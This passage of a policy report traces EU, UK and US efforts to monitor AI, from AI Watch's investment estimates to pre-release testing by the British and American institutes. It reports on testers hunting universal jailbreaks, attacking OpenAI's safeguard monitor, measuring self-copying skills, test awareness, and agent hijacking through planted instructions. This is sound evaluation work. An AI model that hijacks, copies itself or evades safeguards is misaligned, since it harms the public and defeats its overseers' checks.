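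Using this definition, the JRC mapped the companies, universities, research institutes and public authorities active in AI worldwide between 2009 and 2018. The map showed what each country specialised in, who held patents and who worked with whom. In February 2020 the team published its first review of national AI strategies, which sorted policies under five headings, from education to infrastructure, so that governments could compare their plans. The JRC shared this work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that was opening its own AI policy observatory. The JRC also planned to track the uptake of AI in business through case studies that it would revisit at intervals, and it sought help from trade associations. Desruelle and colleagues acknowledged that this part would be neither comprehensive nor statistically robust.

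One project, the AIcollaboratory, did try to track capabilities. It was an online database that recorded which AI systems had been tested on which benchmarks, under what conditions and with what scores. Users could pick a benchmark, such as an image-recognition test, and see how the best results had changed over the years. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the JRC team found that benchmarks and competitions had driven much of AI's recent progress, but that policymakers could not learn from the scores alone what AI systems were able to do.

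### How the investment estimate worked

The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to reach €20 billion a year, but it had no agreed way to measure how close Europe was. Some studies counted venture capital, others the research budgets of large technology companies. In *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*, Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020) used a much broader definition that included staff training, product design and reorganisation alongside research and software. They reasoned that AI, like electricity, would bring most of its benefits in the industries that adopt it.

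Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, applied the method for the third time. They first collected figures for everything that EU countries spent on ten items, whether or not it had anything to do with AI. Most of the numbers came from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. They then multiplied each item by an estimate of AI's share:

| Spending item | Stand-in for AI's share | Value in the higher estimate |
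|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware, software and databases, telecoms equipment | AI patents as a share of information technology patents worldwide | 1.31% |
| Brand, design, organisational capital, corporate training | AI patents as a share of all patents worldwide | 0.2% |
| Research and development | Average of AI's shares of the country's patents and publications | Patents: 0.62% to 4.95%, by country |
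| Pay of IT specialists | AI specialists, estimated from graduate numbers, as a share of all IT specialists | 0% to 4.54%, average 1.05% |
| Pay of university teachers | AI programmes as a share of all university programmes | 0% to 7.55%, average 2.70% |

Most of the zeros in the table mark countries without data. The first row shows how the arithmetic works. The published result for 2020 implies that EU organisations spent about €350 billion on hardware, software and telecoms equipment:

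€350 billion × 1.31% ≈ €4.6 billion

With the other items, total AI investment came to €16 billion. A lower estimate of €12.7 billion used AI's share of patents and publications since 2000 instead of since 2010. The range shows how much the choice of period mattered, and the true figure could easily lie outside it.

This method does not use data on actual AI purchases. If a developer spent €100 million on computers solely to train a model, the estimate would rise by €1.31 million, the same amount as if an insurance company spent €100 million on ordinary office computers. Such errors may partly cancel out across a whole economy, but the method provides no information about a single company.

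It was also slow to reflect change. The patent data ended in 2018, so they would not have shown a shift of equipment budgets towards AI during the pandemic. Even so, Evas and colleagues thought COVID-19 was the most likely reason growth slowed from 43–51% in 2019 to 20–28% in 2020. In the first edition, two databases on spending in areas such as branding and design covered only 19 and 21 member states and stopped in 2015, so Nepelski and Sobolewski filled the gaps with figures from countries with similar investment patterns. Ireland ranked third in the EU in 2020, with just over €2 billion, after a 208% increase the year before, but Evas and colleagues linked such figures to multinationals moving assets and sales proceeds to their Irish subsidiaries.

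The Joint Research Centre (JRC) also made large revisions to its estimates of EU investment in AI. The second estimate in its *AI Watch* series put investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion. The third implies €10.6–12.5 billion for the same year, more than a third higher. One likely cause is that the JRC had begun to use publications as well as patents to estimate AI research, because many AI techniques cannot be patented. Comparing the headline figures from one report to the next would therefore have overstated growth.

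### What became of it

AI Watch ended before the EU adopted the AI Act. It ran from 2018 to 2022, and the data in its dashboards has not been updated since 2020, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page. AI Watch's successor, the Scientific AI Hub, presents the JRC's AI research in general. The AI Office, a new body with legal powers that the Commission set up in February 2024, has the job of supervising developers of general-purpose models.

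The European Commission (2024) said it had begun work in 2023, with the OECD's help, on a new framework to continue tracking national strategies, investment and uptake. According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, the two released a joint method on 26 September 2025 for comparing AI investment in the EU with that in countries such as the United States and Japan. The approach in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* is recognisably the JRC's. It still multiplies national accounts figures by AI shares drawn from patents, university programmes and workforce statistics.

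A new European AI Observatory is supposed to use this method. The Commission announced it in 2025 as part of its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to speed up adoption. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025), the observatory will develop performance indicators and monitor AI developments, impact and future trends. Its first task will be to track public and private investment, according to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance*. AI Watch, which the Commission had launched more than seven years earlier, also covered investment. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) still called the new observatory "upcoming".

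### National observatories

Germany's Observatory for Artificial Intelligence in Work and Society focused more narrowly on how AI would affect jobs, workplaces and social life. The labour ministry placed it inside the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, the ministry's in-house think tank on digital work.

The observatory's work in 2022 included *KI-Indikatoren für das KI-Observatorium des BMAS* (Maham and Semenova, 2022), which collected Twitter data to identify the main voices and current trends in the German-language debate about AI. It also included *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (BMAS, 2022), which summarised an expert dialogue on how people and machines should work together and favoured designing AI systems around people rather than the technology. Both could help a labour ministry understand a public debate. But Twitter posts measure attention, which can rise or fall without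 any change in what AI does at work.

The think tank continued after the change of government in 2025. In a reply to the Bundestag that year, the ministry described continuous foresight work on political, social and technological change, carried out through a contract tendered across Europe. It is less clear how much of the observatory still operates separately within the think tank.

In December 2024, Austria's Ministry of Labour and Economy published *Konzeptdesign* (Walker, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for an observatory of AI's effects on the Austrian labour market. In Italy, a university observatory run by the Politecnico di Milano's management school had carried out two national surveys of AI uptake by early 2020.

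These bodies differed most in who did the measuring. AI Watch's first activity report had 13 co-authors, all from a single JRC unit, so the Commission was building its own expertise. The German ministry had a permanent department but contracted out some of the analysis, and Austria's ministry hired a research company, Joanneum Research, even to design its observatory. Contractors can do good work, but Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to measure AI partly to train their own officials.

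Britain had built less by this stage. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the UK government lacked the infrastructure and tools to track AI developments effectively. It suggested a central function that would deal directly with the developers of foundation models, while regulators in fields such as health or finance supplied context about their fields. Otherwise each regulator might have to assess the same models, and developers would face overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands.

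### What public data could show

Observatories worked best for tracking adoption, investment and skills. These involve thousands of organisations and usually change over years, so a rough figure that arrives late can still be useful. AI Watch found, for example, that the Nordic countries and Ireland invested more than €50 per person in AI in 2020, against an EU average of €36. Investment in France and Germany, already the two largest spenders, was growing faster than average, so the gap within the EU was widening. Evas and colleagues found that the United States invested €21.2 billion and the EU €10.7 billion, excluding the pay of AI specialists and university teachers, which they could not compare. The exact amounts are not very reliable, but the gap is so large that the United States probably invested more even if the errors are considerable.

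The work on skills and uptake has also outlasted the AI Watch name. JRC researchers now study demand for AI skills using online job advertisements and training courses, and the European Commission says its current monitoring of AI uptake builds on AI Watch's methods.

Public data was far less useful for tracking frontier developers. A training run produces no patent or paper while under way, and a company may never publish its internal tests. The AIcollaboratory could record a score only after somebody released it, and even a perfectly maintained version would have had blank fields for a model as secret as GPT-4. More staff and faster updates would have fixed some of AI Watch's faults, such as dashboards that stopped in 2020, but could not have revealed an unannounced model.

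AI Watch studied the European economy and treated AI mainly as a technology that Europe should adopt faster. It could help a minister decide whether to fund more university places in AI, but it was not designed to assess whether next year's models would be dangerous.

### Did it change any decisions?

There is good evidence that officials used this work, but none that it changed a particular decision. On its *AI Watch* portal, the Joint Research Centre says of the AI Act that "our scientific input helped to make it possible". That is plausible for the Commission's own research service, but too general to test. The Commission is more specific about its later reports with the OECD. It says it used their findings on uptake as a baseline for workshops with industry, and their review of national strategies as a baseline for talks on updating those strategies.

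In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had not set up a proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and lacked the governance tools and information it needed to coordinate with member states. It was also unclear how much each country would contribute to the investment target, so there was no EU-wide overview. The Commission replied that AI Watch had monitored the Coordinated Plan from the beginning. Both could be right, because AI Watch estimated Europe's total AI investment, whereas the auditors wanted to know what the money achieved and who had promised to spend it. In 2026, Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* found that the EU still had no consistent method for labelling AI spending in its budget.

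The €20 billion target is the best test of AI Watch's influence, because AI Watch measured progress towards it three times. Its second report projected that investment would pass the target by 2025, and its third expected more than €30 billion by then. These projections gave the Commission a reason to ask whether the target was too low, but the auditors found that the target had not changed since 2018. They also warned that the EU trailed the United States by more than €10 billion. They cited only "estimates" for this gap, but it matches the one in AI Watch's figures.

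In October 2024 the member states responded to the audit by calling for a review of the 2018 targets, which "can no longer serve as a benchmark", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI*. AI Watch's numbers may have contributed to that change of mind, but governments acted only after an auditor with the standing to criticise the Commission had taken up the issue, two years after AI Watch had closed.

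## The UK institute and testing by agreement with developers

In 2023, Britain asked AI companies to let government scientists test their models before public release, an arrangement known as pre-deployment testing. It did not build an observatory on the scale of AI Watch. Because the testers examine the model itself, they can find things that counting patents or papers would not reveal. But companies can refuse these tests, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

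### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and found that the science department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the summit they hosted at Bletchley Park.

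The founding document gave the institute three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safe, and sharing information among governments, companies and researchers. Its tests would cover dual-use capabilities (skills such as chemistry or hacking that can also do harm), effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of control (when people can no longer direct or stop a system). The document also said that the institute was not a regulator.

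The institute is legally part of a ministry. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still listed it there in November 2026, although by then the government had a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. No Act of Parliament defines the institute's work, so ministers can change its name or remit by announcement. The lack of a statute also let it grow quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, counted more than 30 technical researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. The institute had also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

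The institute's public budget figures are hard to compare from year to year. After the first £100 million, the government promised in the founding document to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. In 2025 the institute gave its funding as £66 million a year on its website. The 2026 Budget added £500 million to the £200 million in the previous spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement did not give the institute's share. Bloomberg nevertheless calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

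### "Safety" becomes "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

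Kyle called this the logical next step, and Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers had explicitly removed bias from its remit without saying who would deal with it. Other critics saw the change as a gesture towards the new Trump administration, because Britain had joined the United States three days earlier in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Hogarth and these critics could both be right, because the new name might please the administration without changing much of the institute's work.

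The institute's later work suggests that it kept most of its research programme. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published ten months after the change, lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence as subjects the institute tests. Autonomy and human influence were both in the 2023 plan. However, ministers dropped work of a kind that had succeeded elsewhere, and a British version of NIST's tests for demographic disparities in face recognition would now fall outside the institute's remit.

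### How a test before release works

Each test depends on an agreement with the developer. At Bletchley, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft accepted that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. Their statement had no legal force, and the institute still had to negotiate the practical terms with each company, which was slow. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute any access before a release. The institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

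The developer then provides access, which can take several forms:

| Form of access | What testers receive | What they can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The model roughly as customers will get it | How the product behaves, and whether its safeguards hold | A refusal can hide a dangerous ability |
| Safeguards removed | A version that answers requests the product would refuse | What the model is able to do | Shows nothing about the safeguards |
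| Information on internals | The design of the safeguards, the model's private reasoning or its internal activity | Why a defence fails, or whether the model suspects a test | Exposes the company's most sensitive material |

These forms work best together. Suppose a model refuses every question about growing a virus. Testers using the ordinary interface cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answers. If a version without safeguards then gives expert answers, the safeguards are the public's only protection, and the testers know to attack them next.

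In September 2025, OpenAI described how the institute's testers had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes of its defences, and access to the private reasoning of the monitoring model that decides what to block. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes. An ordinary customer, without this access, would have had to find the same weaknesses by trial and error.

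The developer also decides how long the test lasts, and no rule sets a minimum. The reports on both 2024 tests warned that the testers had worked for a limited period and might have found more with more time. Short access usually makes a model look weaker than it is, because it takes time to draw out a model's full capabilities.

The institute uses several kinds of test within that period. Automated question sets cover many topics quickly. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Longer exercises give the model tools and a goal, such as taking over a simulated company network. Specialists also try to get past the safeguards by hand, looking above all for a "universal jailbreak", a method that works for almost any forbidden request.

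The results go first to the developer, which can fix a weakness before release but does not have to. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. The results also go to officials and ministers, but the public sees much less. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models but identified them only by colours. For its first two years it shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

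Confidentiality is a condition of access, since no company would share the design of its defences if the details might appear in a public report. As a result, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer released a model despite a bad result, or whether ministers objected. The institute also needs the company's permission for future tests, which gives it a reason to be tactful about its current findings. This does not prove that it has softened them, but outsiders cannot easily check.

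### What the institute has found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was the institute's first public overview of its results, and the closest thing any government had produced to the continuous measurement that Whittlestone and Clark proposed. AISI had been running evaluations since November 2023, so it could compare successive generations of models:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
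|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | About 10% in early 2024 | About 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Success on tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | 5% in 2023 | 60% |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | About 10 minutes | More than 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

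Only the last row shows a clear improvement in safety, and the improvement is modest because the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The self-copying tests covered separate skills in simplified settings, so a model that passes 60% of them could still fail to copy itself in the real world, where it would need to complete every step. The report also covered how people use AI. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults, a third had used it for emotional support in the past year. A narrower reading of "security" might have excluded this question.

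An annual overview can miss a sudden jump in capabilities, so the institute's evaluations of individual models have become its more timely publications. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

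The harder test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average is probably the better measure for monitoring because it could show models getting closer to completing the attack, whereas the number of completed attacks would have stayed at zero until April and then jumped.

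The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* pointed out. The result therefore applies to poorly protected networks and does not show what the model could do against a company whose staff would notice the intrusion and respond.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had finished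 that simulation before. By mid-May the British government had two sets of test results from its own scientists, weeks before Epoch AI published its review of the public evidence.

The institute has also reported problems with its methods. Its December 2026 findings on test awareness were one warning. Another came from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 29 November 2026, as reported in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

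Burnham had the letter published the next day, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Few monitoring bodies have such direct access to someone with the authority to act. The letter's effect is hard to judge, because Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and AI tools had apparently helped attackers hit the work and pensions ministry days earlier.

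### When access stopped

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first, although American testing organisations had received access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). There had been a warning in June, when US export restrictions temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models.

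On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. If so, either earlier US reviews had finished in time for the institute to run its own tests, or nobody had enforced the policy. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts the episode as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

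*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position by 11 October. The next day, ministers said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. The institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. That is a long time for a unit whose job is to warn ministers early, and the model had relaxed safeguards and a small group of approved American users. The institute had done nothing to cause the interruption, which showed that its access depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies.

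### The pilot Britain did not adopt

In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a pilot in which developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit. Alternatively, the taskforce could run the pilot, or a separate body modelled on the National Cyber Security Centre's partnership for sharing information with industry. A single body would receive the reports so that companies did not have to answer the same question several times. Only a few trusted staff would see the full reports, and a protocol agreed with the companies would set out who else in government could read each item.

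The taskforce and the institute put testing first. Testing produced evidence that a government could check for itself, whereas a report on a training run contains mostly the developer's own account. But such reports would have reached officials earlier than test results. Officials might have known Mythos 5.1's planned scale, and perhaps its first test scores, well before they lost the chance to test it.

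The pilot was also voluntary, so the White House could have asked companies to withhold the reports too. It might have had less reason to, because a table of scores and computing power does not give anyone access to a powerful hacking tool. With both arrangements, Britain would have been less likely to lose all its information about a model at once.

### Should testing be a legal right?

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. Later that year Kyle said he would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and give the institute more independence from ministers. No such bill appeared in 2025. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails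 for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

The committee listed ten gaps, including no statutory powers of access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to restrict or halt a release. It praised the institute's work but argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if every developer shared everything, a company could still release a model that a tester had found to be dangerous. The committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

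In September some members of the House of Lords had gone further and asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the response that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. This dependence is central to the case against statutory powers. The committee itself acknowledged that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain can set conditions for companies that want to sell there, but they can sell later or not at all.

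Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that this was already happening. She cited GovAI research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She also wrote that slow access to the best models would hurt British cyber defence, because defenders use those models to find flaws. The release figures only partly support her argument, because Britain had no frontier AI law at the time and something else must explain at least some of the delays there. The higher EU figure is consistent with her view that rules add to delays.

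Compulsion might also change the quality of the access. A law can require a company to hand over a model for a fixed number of days. It would be harder to require the company's engineers to explain their prototypes and work through a dozen reports of weaknesses, the kind of help OpenAI gave in 2025. Supporters of statutory powers can reply that a legal minimum would not stop a company from offering more.

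The Mythos 5.1 case showed that a voluntary promise gives little assurance once a more powerful government objects. But a British law covering only products on the British market would not have applied, because Anthropic had offered the model only to American organisations. A wider law would have forced Anthropic to disobey either the British or the American government. Statutory powers would be more useful in ordinary cases, such as a company that sells its model in Britain but allows too little time for testing, or one that ignores the testers' findings.

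Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. It could help the government set requirements for British testing firms that work on critical infrastructure, and use its position outside both AI superpowers to lead research on verifying claims about how a company trained or tested a model. They warn against overstretching the technical staff. Their plan would make the institute more resilient but would not replace the early warning that only a test before release provides.

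The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was designed to toughen security rules for essential services such as energy and health, and to require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would consider also using the bill to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government tabled an amendment to the bill a week later.

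Accounts of that amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith read it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. She also objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

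Even on Smith's reading, the clause would reach developers through the services that use their models, so it would be an indirect way to obtain a model that nobody in Britain is using yet. The details would also have to wait for secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. On 30 November the bill was still not law, and Burnham was asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluations.

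## The US centre under two administrations

The United States began testing AI models at almost the same time as Britain, with much less money and, later, much more turmoil. Its testing unit is in the Commerce Department, within NIST, whose face recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had held up as an example. The unit has had three names in three years: the AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) from the autumn of 2026. Like the British institute, it has no statute of its own.

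### From safety to standards

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models and required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. The reporting requirement later ended with the order. The department announced the institute two days after the signing.

As in Britain, access to models came through agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. The two companies promised NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests and did not cover all the frontier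 companies. The institute published the results of its joint tests with the British later in 2024, though the agreements did not require it to.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The institute stayed in NIST, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into CAISI. Slides from NIST (2025) describe the new centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them.

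By March 2026 the centre had five priorities, listed in another presentation (NIST, 2026). It would support the adoption of AI across the American economy, shape the international environment in favour of American AI, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect that AI from adversaries. The centre could test what American models might do wrong as part of "secure deployment", but the first two priorities give it a stake in the commercial success of the companies whose models it tests. The British institute did not take on a duty to promote an industry when it changed its name.

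The centre's access to models nevertheless grew. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It could now evaluate models from five developers before release and receive information from them afterwards. The developers took part voluntarily, and the centre could not delay a release.

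### Tests of Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the administration asked the centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The centre's best-known public work came from the second task.

The first evaluation, of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, appeared on 30 September 2025. The centre tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models outperformed DeepSeek's on nearly every benchmark, by the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models cost more to use and were far easier to jailbreak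 and to hijack (to take control of an AI agent through instructions planted in the material it reads). They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

That last ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 1% to 4% matters less than one from 20% to 80%. The cost and security findings are more useful to a company choosing a model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also placed DeepSeek behind its American rivals in adoption, but warned that its products were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. Digital Watch reports download growth of nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

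The centre evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. It used nine benchmarks across five fields and called V4 the most capable Chinese model so far in those fields. Seven of the benchmarks show how much the picture depends on the choice of test:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
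| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |

DeepSeek was level with or close to the best American model in the table on mathematics, but scored less than half as much on the cyber test. On the two software tests, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 points on PortBench, which the centre built and kept private.

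Most of the difference probably comes from PortBench being harder, rather than from DeepSeek having trained on the public test. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, shows almost the same pattern, with gaps of 8 and 37 points. Either way, an official who had seen only the public score would have thought the two countries were much closer in software than they were. This is good evidence for the old argument that governments should build some of their own tests.

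Overall, NIST put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The table does not include Mythos Preview, so the gap to the best American model was probably larger, at least in hacking.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need an agreement to test them. It also did not risk losing future access by publishing its findings, as it would have with an American developer.

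### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which unnamed people said that the White House had forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

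Nobody disputes that Burns lost the job within days or that Chris Fall replaced him, but the claims about the White House's role and motive come from anonymous sources.

Fall led the centre for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, also took over as acting director of the centre. An unnamed Commerce official said the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor "in the coming weeks". More than three months later the centre still had no permanent head, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

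### The end of most public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. According to a summary of that report, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing assessments until the government had carried out a new executive order on AI security. Companies would still submit models, but the results would mostly stay inside government. The Standing also says the centre has published more than 40 evaluations, but that number looks too high for public reports and may include tests the centre never released.

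One of two letters from Congress on the matter came from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, had expertise the work needed. But he argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure products.

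Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick sharper questions on 13 August. He asked the reasons for the departures of Burns and Fall, the reported block on publishing, and the reported removal of documents about the centre's agreements with companies. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer. Citing press reports, Khanna describes the White House as having ousted Fall too, but the Commerce Department's account is different.

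The halt was not complete. Updates listed on the centre's NIST website include an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and joint work with the British institute, all posted after the reported order. In July the two bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations.

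Even the centre's reports on Chinese models had become narrower. Khanna cited news stories saying that the latest reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had specifically asked the centre to study. The words "as appropriate" allowed the administration to leave such results out, but he saw no good reason to do so while Chinese models were improving quickly.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some test results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. The case is weaker for a summary score and hardly applies to findings about propaganda.

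### Executive Order 14409

The order behind the halt was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure against AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 sets up a new way for the government to examine frontier models, and the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lays out how it should work:

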